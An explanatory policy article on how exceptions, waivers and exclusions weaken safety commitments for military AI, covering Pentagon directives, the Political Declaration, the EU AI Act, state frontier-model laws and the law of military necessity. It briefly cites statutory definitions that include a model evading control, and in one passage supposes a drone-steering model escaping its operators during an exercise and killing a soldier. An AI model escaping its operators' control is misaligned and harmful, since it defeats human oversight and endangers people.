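# Operational exceptions in safety commitments for military AI

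## Military AI safety commitments and why they have exceptions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets, steer weapons and handle office work. Governments, militaries and software suppliers have made many promises about this use. A *safety commitment* is a promise to test, monitor, report on or limit a military AI system, or to keep people in control of it. It may appear in a law, a directive, an international declaration, a company's policy or a contract. An *operational exception*, or carve-out, is wording that lifts or weakens such a promise because of military operations or procedures. The best-documented exceptions are American and date mostly from 2025 and 2026.

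### What armed forces do with AI

Emil Michael is the chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He divides the department's uses of AI into office work, intelligence and warfighting, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026). Within about two months of its launch, 1.2 million of the department's three million people had used GenAI.mil, a platform that offers them commercial chatbots for research, documents and spreadsheets. As an example of intelligence work, Michael said that an analyst who can look through 1,000 satellite images could cover a million if software picked out the anomalies.

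Much of the controversy concerns *decision-support systems*, which analyse data and offer options or recommendations to a commander, who still makes the decision. The best-known American one, Maven, began in 2017 and identifies objects in imagery and video. The Pentagon listed 378 AI uses of all kinds in February 2026, its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and published the figure that October in *Artificial Intelligence*. US forces have relied on Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems for work ranging from logistics to cyber operations. The tools are also getting faster. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described one built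 on software agents.

Such a system can still cause harm when a person makes the final decision. According to Homeland Security Newswire, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. An *autonomous weapon system*, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it.

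### Where the commitments come from

Some commitments are rules that a state sets for its own forces. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, added six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021, and in 2022 set out 64 tasks for carrying them out. Its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons.

Law is a second source, though a patchy one. International humanitarian law binds armed forces whatever tools they use, but legislation written for AI tends to exempt military uses. The EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and similar exemptions recur across the countries covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Military rules may apply instead, but governments often do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist.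 Other laws leave out military uses without expressly exempting them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) observed that lawmakers behind measures such as Illinois's SB 315 have followed the AI companies' own list of catastrophic risks, which puts cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction at the top and omits military decision support.

States also make promises to one another. The United States developed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By that November, 32 states had endorsed it, but it has no legal force.

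Finally, the companies that build the models set terms for their use. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire with no human involvement, and its clash with the Pentagon over those two limits dominated the subject in 2026. Government buyers can also set limits through contracts, and SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, treats military procurement as one way states carry out their policy commitments and legal obligations. Contracts can also loosen limits. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even one that the supplier's own policy prohibits.

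### Testing, reporting and human control

The commitments differ a good deal in wording, but most of them come down to three duties.

*Testing* means checking that a system works safely, both before and after it is fielded. The Political Declaration's endorsers agreed that testing should be rigorous, cover a system's whole life and include monitoring of any system that keeps learning. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon advisers, one of whom helped to develop the declaration, explained that testing should be more rigorous when a failure could do more harm. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, asked more specifically for trials under real-world conditions, attention to rare and extreme cases, and a way for the system to fall back safely when it fails. Testing after fielding matters more for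 AI than for a rifle because AI products change. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and tests of an older model are only a rough guide to how safely a newer one works.

*Reporting* means telling someone outside the unit that uses the system what it does, how it performed in tests and what went wrong. The recipient may be a higher headquarters, an oversight office, a legislature, the supplier or the public, and it matters a great deal how far removed they are from the unit. The Political Declaration provides for audits only by a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks state that this provision does not require anyone outside the defence establishment to be able to check the work. The endorsing states also promised to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but they decide how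 much to publish.

*Human control over force* means that a person who understands the system, and has time to think, decides when it may do harm and can stop it. Under the Political Declaration, AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command, and forces should be able to disengage or switch off a system that does not behave as intended. They should also train people against *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine's advice without thinking. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross stated the duty most broadly, telling the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

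Losing one of these duties weakens the others. An operator who has never seen the test results has little basis for overruling the machine, and if nobody reports a failed test, the officials who could withdraw the system will not know that they should.

### How a promise gives way

Drafters have several ways of letting a commitment yield, and the differences affect who decides and whether anybody notices.

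- An *exclusion* keeps military AI outside a rule from the start, so that nobody has to decide anything case by case. Federal agencies must compile inventories of their AI uses, for example, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in a 2025 review.
- A *waiver* is a decision by a named official or body to lift a rule that would otherwise apply. Hegseth's strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement that does not come from statute.
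- A *conflict clause* makes a commitment yield wherever it clashes with something else, such as a contract, an order or normal procedure. A supplier might promise, say, to log every use of its model unless logging interferes with standard operations.
- A *trigger* is the condition that must hold before an exception applies. "Urgent military need" is a typical one.

### The military's case for exceptions

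Urgency comes first in most official arguments, and it covers two different situations. Hegseth's strategy is about a race between countries that will last for years, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him calling delays in testing and approval "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Michael's example is a Chinese hypersonic missile launch. He told DefenseScoop that the defenders would have 90 seconds to bring the missile down, and that human reactions may be too slow.

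The 90-second case is a strong argument for letting a defensive system fire without waiting for a person to confirm each shot, but it does not justify skipping tests that engineers could have run a year earlier. If anything, it makes those tests more important, since nobody will have time to correct the machine. Skipping or shortening tests needs the argument from the race. The strength of that argument depends on how large the lead is and what the untested system might do, so the slogan "speed wins" is not enough to establish it.

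Militaries have good reason to be careful about who reads their reports on AI systems. A published test report would show an enemy where a system fails. Adversaries also have reason to corrupt the data that military AI draws on, as Homeland Security Newswire pointed out, and a public list of data sources would help them choose what to attack. The same risks are a much weaker reason for not writing a report at all.

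Officials also object to a private company inserting itself into the chain of command, which in a democracy runs from elected leaders down to the unit. Michael argued that a company which adds its own rules to those Congress has passed is taking over a decision that belongs to the president, Congress and the agencies. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. It warns that an officer may choose freely, but only within options, refusals and defaults that the supplier has fixed in advance, so a company's safeguards can themselves erode human control. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and three other scholars of law, ethics and technology replied that appealing to existing law does not settle the hard question of who interprets that law when the military and its supplier read it differently.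 The chain-of-command argument also applies only to limits that outsiders impose. The Pentagon's own testing rules come from inside the chain of command, so the argument helps to show who may waive them but gives no reason to do so.

Officials also fear that a tool will stop working in the middle of an operation. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked its partner Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, then the only AI model cleared for classified work. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a threat. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him worrying that a guardrail or a refusal might cut in during "the next fight like this one" and leave troops at risk. He gave no example of a refusal that had interrupted an operation. The risk is still real for any force that depends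 on one supplier, and Michael's remedy was partly to sign up several. But a model can also put troops at risk by being wrong, which is part of why people want to test it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways".

Michael's most practical point is that exceptions are hard to list in advance. Negotiators from Anthropic offered to consider exceptions as cases came up, but he told Pirate Wires that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department" or predict the future. This concern has some merit, but his solution, to permit every lawful use, is the broadest one possible.

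### The worry that the exception covers the rule

Emergency exceptions are usually narrow because emergencies are rare, but armed forces in action routinely face urgency, secrecy and orders from above. If a defence ministry promised to test every AI system except where military operations required otherwise, the promise would hold for payroll and recruitment systems, which also count as military AI in Steene and Jenks's reading of the Political Declaration. It could lapse for target selection, the use most people had in mind when they asked for the promise.

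Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy writing in his own name, explains in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* why few other checks would make up for a weakened safety commitment. When a civilian chatbot invents a court case, a judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, the rejected applicants sue. Military AI faces much less of this scrutiny. Classification keeps the data from independent reviewers, courts defer to the executive, rivalry rewards whoever fields a system early, and the harm from errors falls on taxpayers, soldiers and civilians far more than on the institution that bought the system. Written commitments therefore have to provide some of the checks that lawsuits and markets provide elsewhere.

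Requiring that military AI still be used lawfully is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Sullivan's example is the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza, where tools such as Lavender and Habsora helped raise the number of targets it identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. Even if every target was lawful, many more targets can mean many more civilian deaths without any breach, because the law weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time. Outsiders cannot say how accurate the tools were, and Sullivan does not claim to know. He bases his case on how military institutions work rather than on a count of failures. This is a weakness, though secrecy is also why no good count exists.

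Few critics want to eliminate exceptions entirely. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but the proposal includes waivers for operational commanders and blanket exclusions for time-critical defence. The disagreement is mostly about how wide an exception should be, who may use it and who is told when it is used.

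### Exceptions, breaches and promises without force

An exception is part of the rule, so nobody breaks the rule when an official with the right authority waives a review. A *breach* occurs when someone bound by a rule disregards it and no exception applies, as when a programme office fields a weapon without seeking the required senior approval or a waiver.

Many of the publicly recorded shortfalls in military AI safety needed no exception, because the commitment was never binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's 2026 review, said of the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Of ten officials working on ten AI projects, four told her team that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would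 monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps. Department-wide figures also show shortfalls. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 remained incomplete in April 2026, that the Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities.

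Companies can also withdraw a commitment entirely. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Dorsey and colleagues note. The withdrawal applied in both peace and war.

Some states do not make these commitments at all. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that China and the United States both declined to endorse a declaration on responsible military AI produced by a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Forty states had signed when RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted them, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's text. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. On autonomous weapons, governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave experts two years to draft an international instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite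 lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

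## The parts of an exception clause

A hypothetical defence ministry has a single rule about AI: "No targeting model is fielded until independently tested." A targeting model is software that proposes targets to a commander, and "independently" means that the testers answer neither to the unit that uses the model nor to the firm that built it. The rule has no exceptions, but sooner or later someone in the ministry will want one. Depending on its wording, the exception might suspend the rule for one difficult week or cancel it altogether.

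### Seven questions to ask of a clause

1. *What triggers it?* A trigger can be an event, such as an attack, or a standing condition, such as a tight schedule. For the waiver in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), it is "urgent military need", which the directive does not define.
2. *Who decides?* A clause is safer when the person who wants the exception cannot also grant it. Four senior officials may request a waiver of Directive 3000.09's senior review, but only the deputy secretary of defense can approve one. If a clause names nobody, the decision falls to whoever happens to be applying the rule.
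3. *Which duties does it lift?* The Directive 3000.09 waiver removes the senior review and leaves the testing requirements in place. The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, went much further. Its chief AI officer may waive any requirement of its AI policy, including the prohibitions on certain uses, as long as the law and government-wide policy allow it, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.
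4. *For how long?* The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, and caps any exception at one year. A Pentagon memo on counter-drone systems, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarised, allows interim approvals while officials finish the longer-term documentation. An approval of that kind may last as long as the paperwork does.
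5. *What safeguards remain?* A ministry that skips a test can still confine the untested model to one region, or have a second analyst confirm each target it proposes. NSPM-11 calls for "appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight" and leaves agency heads to work out what is appropriate.
6. *Who learns of it?* Under NSPM-11, agency heads report exceptions to two of the president's own advisers. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defence committees, so the news reaches another branch of government.
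7. *Who can check?* A committee that receives a letter citing "urgent military need" knows that a waiver exists. It cannot tell whether the need was urgent unless it also sees the evidence, and it cannot do much about a bad waiver unless it can end the exception or reach someone who can.

A clause can sound careful and leave most of these questions open. Suppose the invented ministry adds a sentence to its rule: "In urgent cases the programme manager may field an update before testing is complete, with such safeguards as are practicable." The sentence clearly lifts one duty, testing, and names the person who decides. But that person's performance depends on delivering updates on time. "Urgent" is undefined, and a busy manager could find no safeguards practicable. The exception has no end date, and the manager doesn't have to tell anyone about using it, so nobody else is in a position to check.

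### Why the trigger matters most

The trigger determines how often the other six questions come up. If emergencies fill ten days in a year, a clause that suspends the rule during emergencies leaves it in force for the other 355, even if the rest of the clause is badly drafted. A clause that suspends the rule for "normal military procedure" can apply on all 365 days, because armed forces follow normal procedure every day. Strict reporting would not fix this, because it would only notify an oversight committee that the rule was not in force.

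Who controls the trigger also matters. Emergencies usually come from outside, often from an enemy. But an armed force writes its own procedures, so when an exception depends on those procedures, the force can trigger it by changing a schedule or handbook for reasons unrelated to testing.

Suppose, for example, that the ministry's rule makes an exception for "normal update schedules". The supplier delivers an update every 30 days, each update replaces the previous version on the day it arrives, and a full independent test takes 45 days. If testing of version 1 starts on the day it enters service, it finishes 15 days after version 2 has replaced it. The same happens with every later version, so the ministry pays for every test, but no version is still in service when its test ends. If a version fails, it is too late to withdraw it, though the result might still be a useful warning if the newer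 version shares the flaw.

When updates arrive every 30 days and a test takes 10, each version is untested for its first 10 days in service and tested for the remaining 20. In general, the tested period is the update interval minus the length of the test, or zero if the test takes longer than the interval. This period can shrink without any change to the rule, through decisions that would not look like safety decisions to the people making them. If the supplier begins to deliver updates every 15 days, a 10-day test leaves a tested version in service for only 5 days in 15. If the ministry cuts its testing staff and the test grows to 20 days, a tested version is in service for only 10 days in 30.

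Without an exception, the ministry would hold each update back until it passed. With a 45-day test, every update would reach the unit 45 days late, and the model in use would be between 45 and 75 days old, compared with 0 to 30 days if the unit took updates at once. The testers would also have to work on two versions at a time for part of each month. But once the first version had passed, the unit would always have a tested model. Whether the delay is justified depends on the updates. Waiting 45 days for slightly better image recognition does little harm, but waiting 45 days for a fix after the enemy has learned to hide missile launchers from the model could lead to deaths. The second case is a good reason for an exception triggered by that kind of event, but not for one triggered by the calendar.

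These numbers are invented, but Hegseth's target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their release creates the same problem. The target is a deadline rather than an update interval, though it is also too short for a 45-day test.

Drafters who write "normal procedure" into a clause may have no bad intentions. They may only want to keep a promise about AI from blocking routine work, such as patching a known security hole. They could get the same result by naming security patches instead.

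Emergency triggers can also be read broadly. If "urgent" includes a race with China that will last for years, the exception applies almost as often as one for normal procedure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the "urgent military need" waiver among the significant loopholes in Directive 3000.09. But an official still has to claim that an emergency exists, and a reviewer may find that claim false. A reviewer could rarely find this with an exception for normal procedure, because a unit's claim that it was following its normal procedure will almost always be true.

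### Five forms, one rule

Most exceptions take one of five forms. Exclusions, waivers and conflict clauses are the most familiar. A *deference phrase* is loose wording, such as "consistent with operational requirements", that weakens a duty without stating when it can be set aside or who decides. A *borrowed limit* is a commitment that takes its content from another rule, so anyone who can change that rule can change the commitment.

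The table shows how many days out of 30 a tested version is in service when each form is added to the invented rule. It assumes that every version passes, and that testers keep testing a version after it enters service only if they are required to.

| Form | Invented wording | With a 45-day test | With a 10-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | "No targeting model is fielded until independently tested." | 30, with updates 45 days late | 30, with updates 10 days late |
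| Exclusion | "This rule does not apply to software that only recommends targets." | No test required | No test required |
| Waiver | "In an emergency, the deputy minister may waive this rule for one update." | 0 for the waived update | 20 for the waived update |
| Conflict clause | "… unless testing would conflict with normal update schedules." | 0 | 20 |
| Deference phrase | "… consistent with operational requirements." | 0 or 30, depending on the reader | 20 or 30, depending on the reader |
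| Borrowed limit | "No targeting model is fielded without the testing that ministry policy requires." | 30, until the policy changes | 30, until the policy changes |

The exclusion does the most damage in this case because the model only recommends targets. Shortening the test makes no difference because no test is required. Exclusions fail at their boundaries, and the failures go unnoticed because an official who decides that a system lies outside the rule has granted no exception and has nothing to report. Exclusions also become outdated as technology changes. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, which was a fairly clear line when the weapon was the missile or the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should now count as a weapon system, and that this requires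 a new definition. The one advantage of an exclusion is that anyone who reads the rule can see it.

A waiver needs an official's signature, so it records a name, a date and usually a reason. The danger is repeated waivers. With an update every 30 days, the deputy minister would need to sign about twelve a year to keep the newest model in use, and by the third or fourth somebody ought to ask whether the rule or the schedule is wrong. A single waiver for the whole system would remove that prompt. If it ran for a year, the maximum under NSPM-11, it would cover about a dozen updates. Returning to the rule would then be difficult. If testing had lapsed along with the duty to test, the last tested version would be a year old when the waiver expired, and the unit would have a stronger case for renewal than it had for the original waiver.

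A conflict clause applies without anyone's signature, so a 30-day schedule always overrides a 45-day test. The word "unless" removes the whole testing duty, however small the conflict. The drafters could instead have made the schedule yield to the test, or made testing yield only "to the extent of" the conflict, which would still require the ministry to do whatever part of the test fits into the schedule.

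The deference phrase is the hardest part to interpret. A tester could take "consistent with operational requirements" to mean that the tests should suit the conditions in which the unit fights, and that the duty to test still applies. A commander could take it to mean that the ministry tests when operations permit. If a test takes 45 days, the unit always has a tested model under the tester's reading and never has one under the commander's. The wording supports both readings, so neither person can show that the other broke the rule, and the more senior one will probably win a disagreement. The contract language that OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains a similar phrase. It requires the military's use of the models to be consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and safety protocols, without ranking them.

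A commitment that takes its limit from ministry policy can weaken without any change to its wording. If the policy requires a 45-day independent test when the ministry adopts the commitment, so does the commitment. But the policy office, which may never have read the commitment, could later replace that test with a one-day automated check by the supplier, and every update would then pass within a day. Promises that rely on Directive 3000.09 face this risk now, because NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Drafters can guard against it by referring to the rule as it stood on a fixed date. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed.

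A limit can also depend on another rule that requires very little. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a Substack post by inrearkansas, notes that only a few US statutes restrict which weapons the military can use. It argues that none of them is relevant to AI, so a promise of "lawful" use excludes almost nothing. This argument leaves out the law of war, which does restrict how forces may attack but would not make the invented ministry wait for a 45-day test.

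Documents often combine the forms. Directive 3000.09 excludes some systems, lets some classes of weapon skip the senior review, and allows a waiver for urgent need. A duty to report waivers therefore does not cover systems that never needed one.

### Military necessity in the law of war

Lawyers were arguing about exceptions for military need long before military AI existed. International humanitarian law, the law of war, recognises a principle of *military necessity*, which allows a force to use the means it needs to weaken the enemy, within the limits of the law. When a commander's needs conflicted with a specific rule, a German doctrine of the late nineteenth century, *Kriegsräson*, put need first. Under this doctrine, the lack of an exception in a rule meant only that a commander could usually obey the rule and still win, and a commander who truly had to break it could do so.

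The opposite view prevailed after the Second World War. In *In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)* (1948), the United States Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried ten senior German officers, in part for killing civilians and destroying towns in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway. The officers pleaded military necessity. The judges observed that the officers had treated necessity as "a matter to be determined by them", and rejected the plea. The articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations that protected people in occupied territory contained no exception for necessity, so necessity could not excuse violating them. The tribunal convicted eight of the ten.

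The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states in *The Principles of Humanity and Necessity* that a force may depart from a rule on grounds of military necessity only where the rule expressly allows it. In cyber warfare, for example, a force may freeze the enemy's access to its own data if the war imperatively demands it, because the Hague rule on enemy property contains that exception. The rule protecting hospitals has no such exception, so necessity cannot justify a cyber operation against one, although a hospital can lose its protection in very narrow circumstances.

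*The Law of Land Warfare* (1956), the US Army's field manual, justifies the principle on the grounds that the drafters of the rules had already taken military necessity into account. A commander who invokes it again is counting it twice. *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* generalises the point, treating each rule as a balance that states have already struck between fighting effectively and sparing people harm, so neither consideration applies as an additional rule. The ICRC partly disagrees because it thinks necessity and humanity can forbid some acts that no specific rule covers, but it does not let necessity loosen a rule either.

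Under this principle, if the invented ministry writes a rule without an exception, no exception applies. A unit that fields an untested model during a crisis has broken that rule, however good its reasons, and the reasons matter only in deciding how to respond to the breach. The ministry can still write an exception for crises. But the principle counts against the deference phrase, which gives operational need something close to the general power to override rules that the Nuremberg judges refused it.

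The law of war also offers useful rules on duration and proof. Hayashi explains in *Contextualizing Military Necessity* that necessity works only as an exception clause, so the main rule automatically applies again once the need has passed. Some rules permit an act only for "imperative" military necessity, which, according to Crimes of War, places a significant burden of proof on whoever invokes the exception. Either feature would improve most AI clauses. In the invented case, the two together would require the ministry to show why an update could not wait and to return to a tested version when the crisis ended.

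The parallel is weaker in two respects. First, states make the law of war together and no army can repeal it alone, whereas a ministry can quickly amend its own testing rule. Refusing to read an unwritten exception into the rule may therefore prompt officials to write one, though people can at least examine the wording of a written exception. Second, the argument about counting necessity twice depends on the drafters having understood the needs they were balancing. Those who wrote the rule on enemy property knew why a retreating army burns villages, but the author of a 2023 rule on AI could hardly have known how often a model would change in 2026. This is a good reason to revise AI rules often, but a poor one to let each commander decide that a rule is out of date.

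Even an express exception with a narrow trigger depends heavily on who judges it afterwards. General Lothar Rendulic, a defendant in the Hostages trial, had retreated through the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 and destroyed its housing, bridges and ports to slow a Russian pursuit. The Russians did not follow as he expected. The Hague rule on enemy property contained an exception for destruction that war urgently requires. The judges accepted that in hindsight the danger had not existed, but they acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have concluded from the information he had that it did. A crime is harder to prove than a mistaken waiver, so an oversight body could reasonably be stricter. It would still need the kind of evidence the judges had about roads, weather and enemy strength. For an untested targeting model, that means a record of what the official knew about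 the threat and the model when signing the waiver.

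## Laws, declarations and pledges that leave room for military use

Most civilian AI laws exclude military AI altogether, so officials don't need to sign waivers. International declarations do cover military AI, but their wording is so loose that governments seldom need an exception. California took a less common approach by including a clause in a state safety law that gives federal contracts precedence when the two conflict.

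### European law

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes any AI system marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who uses the system, so an army and a contractor running a targeting model for it are both exempt.

EU lawmakers gave two reasons for the military exemption in the AI Act's preamble. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and lawmakers considered international law the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The first reason concerns who may legislate and is hard to dispute for national security proper. The second depends on international law already being adequate. The law of war requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but it sets no standard for testing software, logging its use or reporting its failures, which are the AI Act's main tools.

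The word "exclusively" matters most for *dual-use* systems, which have civilian and military customers. Suppose a firm sells the same face-recognition software to a police force and an army. The firm must meet the act's requirements because the act covers police work. The police must also follow the rules for users, which include assigning trained people to oversee the system, keeping its logs and telling the supplier about serious incidents. The army has none of these duties, although it uses the same software. It may still benefit from the firm's testing for the police, but tests on faces at a railway station do not show that the software works on drone footage of a battlefield. If the army later lends its software to the police, the act applies from then on, and the police must make sure that the software complies.

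Governments could try to stretch "national security" to cover ordinary policing. The EU's Court of Justice has held, in cases about phone and internet records, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so judges can examine whether the claim is justified. No similar check exists for a system that really does belong to the army.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 provides that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The organisation's 1949 statute excludes defence in nearly the same words, so the drafters were following precedent, and the exclusion is poor evidence of what they thought about military AI. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national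 security interests, but only on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions, a condition the treaty does not place on national defence.

A narrower European rule governs the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The 2021 regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets, but allows it for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". This exception covers the missile-defence case that Michael raised. It depends on what a system does, so a general claim of urgency would not trigger it. The rule applies only to the fund's money, so a member state can still pay for the same weapon itself.

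### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and all developers must report serious incidents to the state. The laws bind companies, including some that supply the Pentagon, but not the Pentagon itself.

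All three laws define *catastrophic risk* as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A model that recommends targets to an officer who then approves them will rarely meet this definition, however many people die. The laws also exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". California added this exclusion by amendment, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

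The exclusion is incomplete, because a reportable *critical safety incident* includes some events unrelated to catastrophic risk. Suppose a frontier model that steers drones escapes its operators' control during a lawful American military exercise and kills one soldier. Loss of control that causes a death is reportable in its own right, so the developer would have to tell the state if it learned of the accident. None of the laws requires the military to tell the developer.

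California's law contains a further exception that the other two lack. Under section 5(d) of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the act gives way to a federal body's contract with a frontier developer, but only "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with what the contract requires.

The words "to the extent" and "strictly" keep the exception fairly narrow. Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so supplying a new model to the Pentagon counts as deployment and requires a public transparency report. If the contract forbids the company to reveal that the model exists, publishing the report would breach the contract, so the duty to publish doesn't apply to that model. "To the extent" should leave the company's other duties in place, such as reporting incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services,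 unless the contract forbids those too. "Strictly" should keep the exception from applying when a contract merely makes compliance expensive or awkward.

The exception's weak point is that a contract triggers it, and the company and the agency write that contract. Together they can therefore decide when the state's law applies to them. The clause is not limited to contracts signed before the law existed, and it does not require the company to tell California that it is relying on the exception. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish or report, and a court could then examine the alleged conflict, but the attorney general first has to suspect that something is missing. The clause also covers every federal agency, so a contract with a health department could trigger it just as one with the Pentagon could.

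Section 5(d) does not mention military procedures, but a contract could bring them within its scope. If the Pentagon and a supplier agreed to handle incidents only through the Pentagon's usual channels, reporting an incident to California would conflict with the contract, and ordinary military procedure would displace the state law. The clause covers only contracts between the government and the developer, so it would seem not to apply to a model that reaches the forces through a reseller.

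New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law in most other respects, but it has no contract exception. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts only academic research and a public computing consortium. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, has no contract exception either.

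| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yields to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | No | No |
| Allows redactions for national security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
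| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

In the drone accident, then, a contract could release the developer from reporting in California but not in New York or Illinois. The practical difference may be smaller than it appears in the table, because federal law prevails over state law and no state can compel a company to hand over classified information. Under a separate clause, California's act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. This makes the contract exception harder to justify, since real military secrets were already protected and the exception only adds protection for whatever else the parties put in the contract.

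The redaction rules handle secrecy better than California's contract exception, which may leave the public with no document. A company may black out material to protect national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The public therefore gets a document and can see that material is missing from it.

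Illinois goes further by giving outside auditors access, from 2028, to the unredacted versions of what a company publishes. To protect national security, the company can make them read the files on its premises and restrict note-taking. The audit checks only whether the company has followed the act, so it will not assess how well a model performs in combat. It is still a useful precedent because the legislature dealt with secrecy by limiting how auditors work while keeping the audit.

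### "States should"

By mid-November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article for the Pentagon's news service. The article lists the declaration's ten measures, all of which begin with "States should". Treaty drafters use "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation, so the wording matches the declaration's lack of legal force.

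Six of the ten measures also contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". They ask states to take "appropriate steps", such as legal reviews, and senior officials to "appropriately oversee" high-consequence uses. Personnel should take "appropriate care", users should make "appropriate context-informed judgments", testing should be "appropriate and rigorous", and there should be "appropriate safeguards" against failure. The other four ask states to adopt the principles, reduce unintended bias, let their own defence personnel audit systems and give each system "explicit, well-defined uses".

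The word "appropriate" is sensible because the declaration covers payroll software as well as weapons, and the two don't need equally rigorous testing. But the word can also refer to the circumstances at the time. A ministry that halves its testing during a war can describe the shorter test as appropriate to wartime without contradicting the measure. The ten measures contain no exception for emergencies or military operations, but with wording this flexible a government would hardly need one.

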